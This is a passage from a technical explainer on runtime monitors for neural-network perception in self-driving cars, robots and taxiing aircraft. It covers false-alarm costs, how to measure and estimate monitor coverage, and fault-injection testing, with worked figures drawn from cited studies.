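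For one network, 13.7% of the attempts failed, each after 220 steps. The researchers set the cost of a successful attempt of typical length, 97 steps, at a tenth of a reset. A perfect detector that stopped every failure at once would therefore save about 0.23 resets per failure. Each false alarm would cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to start again on a task it would have completed. The highest false-alarm rate at which the detector still pays is:

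0.137 · 0.23 / (0.863 · 1.24) ≈ 2.9%

Allowing for differences in timing, the range was 2.8% to 3.3% for this network and 2.0% to 2.4% for another. Real detectors need lower false-alarm rates, since they miss some failures and detect others late. One simple monitor caught 88% of the first network's failures, on average at step 133. Intervening on its alarms would have been worthwhile only with a false-alarm rate of 1.0% or less. Its actual rate was 7.25%, so never intervening would have been better.

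Using the recovery movement instead of a reset cut the monitors' excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but on the two main test sets, none of the monitors was clearly better than never intervening. The recovery movement made more failures recoverable for the first network, but fewer when the researchers deliberately weakened it.

These percentages don't apply to cars. All the failures in the study were harmless time-outs, whereas hitting a pedestrian is much worse than braking for nothing, so more false alarms per real failure are acceptable in a car. But real failures are far rarer in driving than the study's one attempt in seven, which lowers the acceptable false-alarm rate. The same calculation still applies, and it shows why developers should test a monitor together with its response.

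### A monitor for taxiing aircraft

Aircraft on the ground move slowly, so a monitor has more time to decide. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a monitor for a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway. The network uses images from cameras on the wings to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line.

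The monitor combines simple limits with timing rules. The heading error should stay within 10°, but it may exceed that limit for up to two seconds at a time, and no more than three times in 20 seconds. The aircraft's speed must stay below 5 m/s. At that speed, an aircraft that actually points 10° off course drifts only 1.7 m sideways in two seconds, so waiting does little harm. A car at 12 m/s would travel 24 m in those two seconds.

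A large estimated heading error can mean that the network is wrong or that the aircraft is off course. The controller should follow a correct estimate back to the centre line but disregard a wrong one. The limit alone can't distinguish the two cases, so the monitor would also need other evidence, such as satellite positions or a runway map. He et al. suggest both as additional signals for a more realistic study.

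They also considered dirt or an insect on the camera lens. The network still works with spots in much of the image, so a monitor that switched it off for every spot of a certain size would cause many false alarms. The researchers therefore used simulations to map where a spot does harm, and found that the sensitive regions lie near the horizon and close to the front wheel. The monitor weights each spot by the risk in its region, checks whether it persists and combines the result with the other checks.

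If the combined result is bad enough, a switch replaces the network's output with that of a fallback, such as a simple estimate of position from earlier movement. Alternatively, the aircraft can stop and contact a remote operator. Stopping is easy at taxiing speed, but an aircraft that stays on the runway may block other traffic. He and colleagues tested the steering network only in a flight simulator, where it performed satisfactorily only between about 9 am and 1 pm because of the light. They report no detection or false-alarm rates for the monitor.

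## What coverage means and how to estimate it

Even if every alarm from a check is right, most of the network's errors may raise no alarm at all. Coverage measures this. It is the share of errors on which at least one check fires, for a stated type of error, in stated conditions and early enough to act:

coverage = P(at least one check fires in time | an error of the stated type occurs in the stated conditions)

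A check with high coverage isn't necessarily useful, since one that raises an alarm in every frame has 100% coverage. Engineers therefore also need the false-alarm rate, measured at the same settings.

### What the number depends on

The definition of an error type has to include the size of the error. Buerkle and colleagues aimed to detect position errors of 1 m because an error that large can put a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. With cells 0.5 m wide and a safety margin of 0.1 m, their lidar test is certain to detect a shift away from the car only if the shift is at least √2 · (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.85 m, plus an allowance for measurement uncertainty. Whether it detects a smaller shift depends on where the laser points fall within a cell, so coverage rises gradually with the size of the error.

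Coverage also depends on timing. In the earlier example with the pedestrian 30 m ahead, the alarm has to come within 0.75 seconds for the car to stop in time, so a check that fires after a full second has effectively missed the error. Buerkle and colleagues counted an error as caught if the check fired in the same frame or the next. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a stricter test. Their monitor could brake a simulated car only in the last two seconds before a crash, and they counted a success only if the car avoided the collision.

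When coverage is averaged over different driving conditions, each condition should be weighted by its share of the errors, not its share of driving time. Weighting by driving time is right for a sensor's error rate. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, use an invented region with 65% sunny, 15% cloudy, 15% rainy and 5% snowy weather, and divide the test hours in the same proportions. Suppose that in this region the network makes one error an hour in dry weather, five in rain and ten in snow, and the checks catch 95%, 70% and 50% of them. Weighting by driving time gives a coverage of 89%, but the checks catch only 75% of all errors, because most errors happen in rain and snow.

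### Why coverage changes when the network does

The mix of errors also changes each time developers retrain the network. Suppose the checks catch 95% of brief position errors and 20% of lasting ones:

| Network | Brief errors | Lasting errors | Caught | Coverage | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 900 | 100 | 875 | 87.5% | 125 |
| After retraining | 100 | 100 | 115 | 57.5% | 85 |

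Retraining removed mainly the errors that were easy to catch, so coverage has dropped by 30 percentage points even though the checks are the same and they miss fewer errors.

Terrosi and colleagues observed such a drop in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained a network to drive, saved it at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios, with and without a monitor that used lidar to detect obstacles. In ordinary traffic, the monitor prevented 76% of the second version's crashes but only 57% of the fifth's. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the results for these two versions were:

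| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version was 26% safer on its own, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. It must have caused more of the dangerous situations that the monitor couldn't handle, because removing errors that the monitor would have caught leaves the number of uncaught errors the same.

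An engineer who measured coverage once and multiplied each new network's crash rate by (1 − coverage), instead of testing the network and monitor together again, would have predicted 0.13 crashes per km for the fifth version, over a third too few. The simulated car was far worse than any real one, and its monitor reacted to the car's driving, not to errors in an object list, so Terrosi and colleagues offer their result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. The result is still a good reason to measure coverage again after every retraining.

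Automotive hardware safety uses coverage classes of 60, 90 and 99% for tests that detect hardware faults. Engineers can list the ways a memory chip fails, but Hoss and colleagues report that a perception task has no complete specification. The classes therefore don't transfer directly to design errors in a network.

### Error types against checks

Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing a monitor against every threat that a safety analysis identifies, since the monitor may work well against one threat and badly against another. A table can show the results only if it contains numbers. In their survey, Schotschneider and colleagues rate three families of monitors with one to three ticks per safety concern, so readers can't tell whether a monitor catches 60% or 99% of the errors.

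The following estimates come mostly from experiments in the earlier sections. A value of 0% means that the check doesn't examine the property that is wrong.

| Error | Checks over time | Shape and parts in one frame | Comparison with a second sensor or raw lidar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object never reported | 0% | 0% | close to 100% for obstacles in the car's way in clear weather |
| Ghost object in a single frame | 98% for cars, about 50% for pedestrians | 7–56% for cars, 1–95% for pedestrians | about 80% |
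| Position always 1 m too far away | 0% | not measured | about 90% |
| Position briefly 1 m off | over 95% if such errors are rare | not measured | about 90% |
| Speed always 3 m/s off | low, reliable only from 6 m/s | 0% | 0% with lidar positions, not measured with radar |
| Speed briefly 3 m/s off | over 90% | 0% | 0% with lidar positions, not measured with radar |
| Wrong class | 12.5% of human labellers' errors | not measured | not measured |

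A column for maps would contain 0% for missed pedestrians and hardly any measured values elsewhere.

The estimates were measured on different detectors and datasets and at different false-alarm rates, so averaging a column would be meaningless. The 80% for ghost objects comes from a check that also raised an alarm in 26% of harmless cases. The ranges for shape and parts are wide because the parts check improved so much after training on the detector's own mistakes. In all the position and speed rows, the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

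Even so, the table is useful for finding errors that the checks may miss. For example, if the reported speed of a car ahead is always 3 m/s too high, none of these checks is known to catch the error reliably. To catch it, a developer could compare the reported speed with the radar's direct measurement, or with the distance covered over one second instead of a tenth.

### How checks overlap

Adding a second check helps only with errors that the existing one misses. If two checks each have 80% coverage, each misses 20%. Their combined coverage depends on how often they miss the same errors:

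| How the misses relate | Missed by both | Combined coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks miss exactly the same errors | 20% | 80% |
| The same half of the errors is hard for both | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| The misses are independent | 0.2 · 0.2 = 4% | 96% |
| Each check is weak where the other is strong | 1.75% | 98.25% |
| No error gets past both | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, each check misses 5% of the easy half and 35% of the hard half. Even if the misses are independent within each half, (0.05² + 0.35²) / 2 = 6.25% of all errors get past both checks. In the fourth row, the half that is hard for one check is easy for the other, so only 0.05 · 0.35 = 1.75% of all errors get past both.

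Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, analysed methods of finding faults in programs, such as testing and code inspection. They proved that two methods together miss more faults than they would if their misses were independent, if and only if the faults that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Using the same method twice never does better than independent misses would give, and it does worse if some faults are harder to find than others. Different methods can do better, provided they have different weaknesses. The same arithmetic applies to runtime checks, though one bad sensor reading can make several of them wrong at once.

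A check with low coverage can be more valuable than one with high coverage if it catches errors that the rest of the system misses. Suppose a system already catches 80% of errors. A new check that catches 85%, including all of those 80%, adds 5 percentage points. A check that catches only 15%, all of which the system misses, adds 15. To find out how much a check adds, engineers need to record which checks fired on each known error, instead of measuring each check's coverage separately.

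### Where the evidence comes from

Measuring coverage requires a list of errors that doesn't depend on the checks. This list usually comes from recorded drives in which people have labelled the true objects. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assume that labelling takes 5 to 90 minutes per image, depending on whether the labeller draws boxes or marks every pixel. Labellers usually work from the car's own sensor data, so they will probably miss a pedestrian hidden from all the sensors by a van.

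Wrong labels become a serious problem when coverage is high. In the lidar test by Bansal and colleagues, most of the apparent misses came from wrong labels. Without manual inspection, the measured coverage would have been 97.8% instead of 100%.

Hoss and colleagues describe other sources of reference data:

- Satellite receivers can locate other road users to within a few centimetres, but only those who carry one. A pedestrian has to wear the equipment as a backpack, which changes how she looks to the car's sensors.
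- Drones can see over parked cars, though trees and bridges block their view.
- A majority vote among the car's sensors could label enormous amounts of driving without human work, but it fails when most of the sensors are wrong.

A simulator provides the exact ground truth for every frame, including objects that no sensor can detect. However, rain, dirt and reflective surfaces affect real sensors in ways that are hard to simulate, so a check's coverage on the road may differ from its coverage in simulation.

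Checking outputs against later frames of the same recording takes less effort. If a pedestrian first enters the object list 18 m ahead of the car, she was almost certainly already there a second earlier, when the car was 30 m away. If she was in view, the network missed her for ten frames. Later frames also reveal speed errors. If the network reported a walking speed of 6 m/s but she moved only 1.4 m in the next second, the reported speed was wrong. A program that processes recordings can search forwards as well as backwards in time, which software in a moving car cannot do.

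But hindsight reveals an error only if the network eventually gets the object right. If the network never reports a pedestrian, no later frame will reveal the mistake. The resulting list therefore overrepresents brief errors, which checks over time are good at catching, so the estimated coverage of those checks will be too high.

### Estimating what nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates how many objects are missing from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) draws on the same idea to audit official registers of rooftop solar panels by comparing them with remote sensing results. In quality control, *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes a version for two inspectors, which uses the numbers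 of defects found by only the first, only the second and both.

For two pedestrian detectors, let L be the number of real pedestrians the lidar detector found, C the number the camera detector found and B the number that both found. If their misses are independent, the camera should find the same share of the lidar's pedestrians as of all pedestrians, so B / L = C / N. The estimated total is:

N = L · C / B

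Suppose each detector has found 120 pedestrians after somebody has removed the ghosts, and 90 of these are on both lists. Then the estimated total is N = 120 · 120 / 90 = 160. The two lists together contain 150 different pedestrians, so an estimated 10 others are on neither list.

This also gives the coverage of a check that compares the two lists. The check flags the 60 pedestrians whom only one detector found, but not the 10 whom both missed, so its estimated coverage for pedestrians missed by at least one detector is 60 / 70, or 86%.

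The estimate is too optimistic if the detectors tend to miss the same people. Suppose half of the pedestrians were walking in thick fog, where each detector finds only 30% of them instead of 90%:

| Conditions | Lidar | Camera | Both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Thick fog | 30 | 30 | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| All together | 120 | 120 | 90 | 160 | 200 |

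The two detectors actually missed the same 50 people, five times the estimate, so the true coverage of the comparison is 60 / 110, or 55%. If misses were independent, two detectors that each find 120 of 200 people would both find only 72 of them. Here the overlap is 90, because both detectors find most of the people in clear air. The formula divides by the overlap, so a larger overlap makes the estimated total smaller.

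Calculating the total separately for clear air and fog gives the right answer only because the cause of the dependence is known and the misses within each group are independent. If both detectors also overlook people in unusual costumes and nobody has thought of this, the estimate is still too low. When two detectors are likely to share weaknesses, the estimated number of unseen errors is best treated as a minimum.

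Ghosts that remain in the lists have the opposite effect. Twenty unnoticed ghosts in the lidar list would raise the estimated total from 160 to 187. Disease registers have a similar problem with wrong diagnoses, and *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts the method to error-prone diagnostic signals.

A related approach uses a statistical model to infer each car sensor's reliability from the redundancy between sensors, without ground truth. Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, using an area that five sensors could all see. When compared with labelled data, the estimates had the right order of magnitude but were not exact. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu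 and colleagues (2023) obtained close estimates on Waymo's public dataset, but these were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. That is a serious drawback, because without ground truth an engineer may not know which settings to trust.

### How many errors a test needs

Suppose the checks catch every error in a test. If their true coverage were only 99%, the probability of catching n independent errors in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So about 300 errors, all caught, are enough to claim at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence. For a coverage of c, the general rule is:

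n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(c) ≈ 3 / (1 − c)

A claim of 99.9% therefore needs about 3,000 errors. If the checks miss any, the test has to be larger:

| Claimed coverage | No error missed | One missed | Two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

Engineers have to choose the size of the test in advance. Berk and colleagues point out that extending or stopping a test because of the errors seen so far biases the result.

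These numbers apply to one type of error in one set of conditions. Testing the seven error types in the table above in four kinds of weather, for 99% coverage in each combination, would take 28 · 299 = 8,372 errors. Because the numbers are of errors, not frames or kilometres, the driving time needed depends on how often the network makes errors. If it makes one error of the right type every ten hours, collecting 299 takes about 3,000 hours of driving, and a better network would need more.

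A confidence of 95% means that checks with less than the claimed coverage would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. Berk and colleagues illustrate the difference with sensors. Suppose only 20% of the sensors that enter a test are good enough, half of these pass, and 5% of the inadequate ones also pass. Out of 100 sensors, 10 good ones and 4 inadequate ones pass, so 29% of those that pass are inadequate.

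They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a probability distribution for the unknown error rate and updates it with the test results. This answers the question engineers ask, but the answer depends on the starting distribution. Showing that a sensor makes fewer than one dangerous error in 10 million hours requires 19 million error-free hours with one common starting distribution and 30 million with another.

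### Why frames are not independent samples

A network that misses a pedestrian for three seconds at ten frames a second produces 30 wrong frames. These frames show the same person against the same background, so a check that catches the error in one frame will probably catch it in the next. Ten such episodes give 300 wrong frames but only ten independent errors. If a check catches them all, the highest coverage the formula supports is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. Treating all 300 frames as independent would wrongly give 99%.

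Berk and colleagues attribute such runs of errors to causes that last a few seconds, such as a gust of rain, low sun or an object that reflects poorly. They propose counting runs of at least a chosen length instead of errors in single frames. These runs are also the errors that matter most, because driver assistance functions usually react only to information that persists over several frames. For coverage, each run would count as one error, and the checks would have to detect it early enough for the car to respond.

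Where no clear run exists, distance travelled gives a rough estimate of how many independent samples the frames contain. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames less than 1 m apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 m. At 12 m/s, a car covers 10 m in about eight frames, so even on this assumption 300 frames amount to fewer than 40 independent samples. The assumption overestimates that number when an object stays in view for longer. For example, a car's perception system may misjudge the length of a lorry it follows for a kilometre, and this counts as one error even if it lasts the whole way.

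Separate episodes can share a cause too. If low sun blinds the camera on the same bend every morning, a month of recordings contains about 30 episodes, but they mostly repeat a single test.

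## Injecting errors to measure coverage

Collecting enough of a network's own errors to measure coverage can take thousands of hours of driving. Fault injection is much faster. Engineers put errors into recorded or simulated drives and count how many the checks catch. They know what they changed, so nobody has to search the recordings for errors. But the result applies only to the errors they chose, which may differ from those the network makes by itself.

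### Three places to inject

| Place | Example | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Fog in the camera image | The detector and the checks together | Errors that the network makes on good data |
| Weights or activations | A flipped bit in a stored weight | The effects of faulty computing hardware | Errors of an intact network |
| Output list | A pedestrian deleted from the list | The checks and everything after them | Whether the network would make this error, and when |

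An engineer who changes the sensor data can't choose which output error results, or whether there is one. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, tested openpilot, a program that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. They used their own lane detector because openpilot's was not public. Artificial rain in the camera images led to a hazard, such as leaving the lane, in 130 of 140 simulated drives, and artificial fog led to one in none of 139. When they instead shifted the lane positions the detector reported, 539 of 540 drives ended in a hazard.

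Coverage should count only the injected faults that make the output wrong. Suppose an engineer adds fog to 1,000 scenes, the object list becomes wrong in 200 of them, and the checks fire on 150 of those 200. Coverage is then 75%. Dividing by all 1,000 scenes would give 15%, but the object list is still correct in the other 800, so the checks should not fire on them.

Changing the network itself simulates hardware faults. Flipping one bit in memory can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 · 10³⁸ or change it by less than a ten-millionth, depending on the bit. These tests reveal little about an intact network that fails to detect people in dark clothing because of its training.

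Changing the output list gives full control over the error and doesn't require a detector, but it leaves everything else the same. If an engineer deletes a pedestrian from the list, the lidar points from her body remain, so the error is easy to catch by checking against raw lidar data. If heavy rain made a real detector miss her, it might also remove some of those points, making the error harder to catch. Monitors that read the network's activations can't be tested this way, because the activations stay normal.

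### A procedure for output injection

1. Run the checks on an unchanged recording or simulated scene and note every alarm. If the list is correct, these are false alarms.
2. Choose the type of error and the object it affects, for example a position error for one pedestrian.
3. Choose several sizes, such as 0.5, 1 and 2 m, since coverage usually rises with size.
4. Choose how long the error lasts, from a single frame to the whole time the object is in view.
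5. Choose how the error develops from frame to frame. It can stay constant, grow steadily or take a new random value each time.
6. Insert the error before the tracker if a detector would cause it, and run the tracker again.
7. Count the errors that trigger an alarm in time, and measure the delay from the first wrong frame.
8. Repeat this with other objects, places and moments.

Step 5 can determine whether a check detects an error. Suppose a position error is always 1 m in size but changes direction at random. When it flips from one side to the other, the pedestrian appears to move 2 m in a tenth of a second, or 20 m/s, which exceeds the check's limit of 13 m/s. If the error stays on one side, the only jumps are 1 m at the beginning and end. The apparent speed is then at most about 11 m/s, including her walking speed, so the check never fires.

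The clean run also shows how many detections are due to chance. If a check fires in 20% of clean scenes and 60% of scenes with an injected error, some of the alarms in the error scenes would have occurred anyway. Assuming that chance alarms are independent of the error, the check detects (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 50% of the errors.

A list made from ground truth lacks the jitter of a few centimetres that even acceptable detections have, so the clean run will show too few false alarms. Recordings are enough to count alarms and measure delays, but finding out whether an alarm would have prevented a collision requires a simulator, because the recorded car doesn't react to the injected error or to the alarm.

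The timing of the injection also matters. Rubaiyat and colleagues prepared 5,640 tests in which the fault began only in a situation that a hazard analysis had identified as dangerous, such as when the car was close to the one ahead and gaining on it. In another 5,640 tests, the fault began at a random time.

| Start of the fault | Runs in which it took effect | Runs with a hazard | Hazards with an alert |
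|---|---|---|---|
| In a dangerous situation | 3,678 | 1,316 | 914 (69%) |
| At a random time | 5,640 | 1,634 | 757 (46%) |

The share of hazards with an alert differs by 23 percentage points between the random faults and the others, although the software and the types of fault were the same. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the random faults lasted until the end of the run while the others stopped when the dangerous situation ended. On average, alerts came 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard, depending on the scenario. The researchers compare these averages with a typical driver's reaction time of 1.8 seconds, but some individual alerts could still have come too late.

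### Three faults in roadside sensors

Geissler and colleagues injected faults into simulated roadside sensors and looked for traces of them in the merged object list. Their system gives each object a probability of existence, based on the three-way split described earlier between belief that the object exists, belief that it doesn't, and "unknown". An implausible property shifts belief from existence to non-existence. For instance, the software multiplies the factor supporting an object's existence by exp(−distance from the road / 3.5 m), so for an object 3.5 m off the mapped road, the factor falls to 37% of its value.

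The software then combines the two sensors' values using Dempster's rule. It multiplies the values for every pair of statements, one from each sensor, discards the pairs whose statements contradict each other ("unknown" contradicts nothing) and scales the rest to add up to 1. Finally, it adds half of the remaining "unknown" value to the belief in existence to get a single probability.

Suppose one sensor reports a car with a belief of 0.8 for existence, 0.1 against and 0.1 unknown. The result depends on a second sensor, to which the system gives a trust of 0.9:

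| Second sensor | Exists | Does not exist | Unknown | Probability of existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the place | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 85% |
| Reports the car with the same beliefs | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 96% |
| Should see the car but doesn't report it | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 30% |

Two further measures help locate a fault. A sensor's miss ratio is the number of objects it should have reported but didn't, divided by the sum of those misses and its observations. Its unexpected observation rate is the share of its observations that fall where it shouldn't be able to detect anything.

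The researchers simulated two sites. One was a stretch of four-lane motorway about 600 m long, with 12 radars spaced 50 m apart. Each radar had a normal range of 90 m but sometimes reported objects up to 100 m away, as real radars do. The other was a city junction in the CARLA simulator, with two lidars on opposite corners. The PointPillars neural network detected objects in the lidar data, and the system tracked 18 objects per frame on average.

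They injected one fault at a time:

| Fault | Probability of existence | Miss ratio | Unexpected observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar 5 turned by a few degrees | Lower from about 200 to 300 m along the road | Higher for radar 5 | Fewer for radar 5 |
| Radar 5's tracker accepts tracks too easily | Lower around radar 5 | Higher for radars 4 and 6 | No clear change |
| Blind spot on lidar 1, as from mud | Lower in the middle of the junction if the spot is large enough | Higher for lidar 1 | No change listed |

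The turned radar no longer detects vehicles near one edge of the road that its neighbour does detect, and its reported tracks run at an angle until they leave the road. It makes fewer unexpected observations because the far end of its view no longer covers the road. The badly set tracker produces ghosts that the neighbouring radars don't report, so the software counts misses for these healthy sensors. The faulty radar's miss ratio hardly changes, because the ghosts also increase its number of observations.

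Lidar 1's blind spot raises its miss ratio because lidar 2 still reports the hidden vehicles. Geissler and colleagues use this to identify the faulty lidar, but many ghosts from lidar 2 in the same area would have the same effect. On the motorway, the faulty radar's ghosts raise the miss ratio on both sides of it, which makes the cause easier to recognise.

Assuming a single fault is reasonable if engineers repair each one quickly, but it leaves unclear how two simultaneous faults would affect the measures. The method is also slow. It averages each measure over five seconds, during which a car at 12 m/s travels 60 m, and diagnoses a fault when the 95% confidence interval of these averages no longer overlaps with the fault-free interval. The method is suitable for a sensor knocked out of position, but it won't reveal in time that a detector has missed one pedestrian.

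The study reports these signatures but no coverage percentage. To measure coverage, the researchers would have to turn radars by many angles, repeat each case in different traffic, and count how often the software found the fault.

### Which output errors cause collisions

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) inserts errors, called hallucinations, directly between perception and control. In the simulation, a self-driving car must cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h, and the car looks for a gap between them.

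The team ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. Both sets included ordinary sensor uncertainty. Only about 1% of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision.

| Injected error | What the software does | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | removes a vehicle | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | removes everything in a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.9 times |
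| Rotated positions | turns all positions by 5° to 25° | 2.5 times |
| Ghost object | adds a vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delay | holds information back for about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.8 times |
| Wrong distance | multiplies all distances to the junction by one random factor | 1.5 times, not statistically significant |

The direction of an error can matter more than its type. Rotating positions by 25° to the right raised the odds of a collision to 7.2 times normal, while rotations to the left caused no clear increase. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the scenario, in which all other traffic comes from the left. The ranking in the table could therefore change at another junction.

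The team also measured how close the car came to other vehicles, but these measurements may be unreliable. For lasting errors, the injection software determined once per run whether the error would occur, with a probability of 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50%, so only about 18% of these runs can have contained an error. The closest distance averaged over all of them was 1.73 m shorter than the normal 8.62 m. If the runs without an error had averaged the normal distance, the runs with one would have had to average less than zero, which is impossible. Something else must therefore have differed between runs with the injection software on and off.

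The collision figures look sounder. The odds of a collision didn't rise at error probabilities of 1% or 5%, but they were 8.5 times the normal value at 50%. The researchers recommend that future studies report how often the errors actually occurred.

The experiment had no monitor, so it provides no coverage figure, but it can help engineers decide which errors to test most thoroughly. They would first need to change the timing of its brief errors. The software drew a new random number for these errors every 14.5 milliseconds, so even at a probability of 50%, a vehicle disappeared for only 29 milliseconds at a time on average. A flicker check would catch such a short disappearance far more easily than a pedestrian missing for a second.

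### A toolkit for sensor faults

A taxonomy and toolkit from November 2026 cover the sensor side. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, lidars and radars into five categories by cause:

| Category | Example | Camera routines | Lidar routines | Radar routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | cracked lens, ageing laser | 15 | 8 | 3 |
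| Environment | fog, dirt, low sun | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | sensor knocked out of position | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software inside the sensor | lost or delayed frames | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Combinations | cracked lens with condensation | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the 94 routines alters real recordings. Faults that vary in strength have four levels, from mild to extreme. The toolkit applies faults in bursts of consecutive frames and labels every frame with the fault, its severity and the affected part of the sensor. It also stores the random seeds so another team can reproduce the test.

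The routines imitate how faults develop over time. A crack keeps its shape throughout a burst, while transient faults get a new random pattern in every frame. Gradual faults, such as an ageing laser, can worsen step by step. A timing fault delivers camera or lidar data 0.1 to 0.8 seconds late, during which a car at 12 m/s travels 1.2 to 9.6 m. Such delays would be a useful test for checks that compare sensors.

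The severity levels don't correspond to measured damage. For lidar in fog, for example, the toolkit weakens each echo by a factor of exp(−2σr), where r is the distance and σ describes the density of the fog, and deletes echoes from beyond 3.912 / σ. With σ = 0.04 per metre, the limit is 98 m. The toolkit therefore keeps an echo from a pedestrian at 30 m, but at only 9% of its strength, and a real lidar might no longer register it.

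Possenti and colleagues did not test any detectors or checks. They advise treating results from the toolkit as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. The toolkit's labels describe the sensor data, so a detector may still produce a perfect object list from a frame labeled "dirty lens". To measure the coverage of output checks, an engineer has to run a detector on the altered data and compare its object list with ground truth.

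### Learning error patterns from a real network

A perception error model statistically imitates a perception system's mistakes. It takes the true objects in a simulated scene and returns a list of the objects a real system might have reported. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed such models because simulating cameras and lidars in physical detail takes a lot of computing power.

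Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, learned one from real data:

1. They ran the perception software of Baidu's Apollo on the 1,000 nuScenes scenes and matched its reports with the labelled objects, allowing a distance of up to 10 m.
2. They divided the car's surroundings into zones 10 m deep and 30° wide, and each zone into four levels of visibility.
3. For each combination, they estimated how often a detected object stays detected and how often a missed one stays missed.
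4. They fitted a normal distribution to the errors in distance and direction.
5. They smoothed the estimates between neighbouring zones, so that a zone with few objects borrows from those around it.

Step 3 gives misses a realistic length. Suppose a detected pedestrian has a 5% chance of being missed in the next labelled frame, and a missed one has an 80% chance of staying missed. In the long run, the share of missed frames is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 20%, and a miss lasts 1 / 0.2 = 5 frames on average. nuScenes has two labelled frames per second, so that is 2.5 seconds. If misses were independent between frames, with the same 20% miss rate, an average miss would last only 0.6 seconds and be much easier to bridge.

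The researchers built one model from camera data, one from lidar data and one from camera, lidar and radar data combined. They ran 500 simulations of each scenario with each model. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera model and in none with the other two. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors were so large that the car didn't recognise the danger. A test that injects only missed objects would not have revealed this problem.

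The model has several gaps for coverage tests. It starts from real objects, so it can't produce ghost objects, a limitation Nascimento and colleagues also point out. It doesn't change classes, sizes or speeds. Apart from an average offset for each zone, it draws a new position error every time, so it would underrepresent real errors that persist and make temporal checks look better than they are.

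*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a simpler error model that includes lasting errors. It distinguishes random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias. A coverage test needs to inject all three, because a check can catch one and miss another.

Piazzoni and colleagues consider a model valid only if the simulated car behaves as it would with the real perception system. Proving this for a model based on real data requires physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier, but they acknowledge that it is arguably less effective.

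### When injected errors differ from real ones

Suppose a team injects equal numbers of ghosts, misplaced objects and missed objects, but the network's own errors are mostly misses:

| Error | Caught | Share of injected errors | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost object | 95% | 33.3% | 10% |
| Misplaced object | 80% | 33.3% | 20% |
| Missed object | 40% | 33.3% | 70% |
| **Coverage of all errors** | | **72%** | **53.5%** |

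The last line is the average coverage across error types, weighted by each type's share. For real errors, this is 0.1 · 95% + 0.2 · 80% + 0.7 · 40% = 53.5%. The team can correct the result without repeating the test if it knows each type's share of real errors, for example from labelled drives.

These shares are uncertain, and misses are the hardest errors to count. If 50% of real errors are misses, 30% are misplaced objects and 20% are ghosts, coverage is 63%. If the shares are 80% misses, 15% misplaced objects and 5% ghosts, coverage is 49%. Reporting coverage as a range of 49% to 63% is more honest than giving a single figure.

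Reweighting by type also assumes that the injected misses resemble the real ones. Deleting pedestrians at random removes many who are close and in plain view, whereas real detectors mostly miss people who are far away or partly hidden. Suppose the checks catch 70% of the easy misses and 10% of the hard ones. An equal mix of easy and hard misses gives the 40% in the table. If 80% of real misses are hard, the checks catch only 22% of them, and coverage of all errors falls from 53.5% to 41%. Dividing the errors more finely, by distance, visibility and duration, corrects for this, but each group then needs enough tests.

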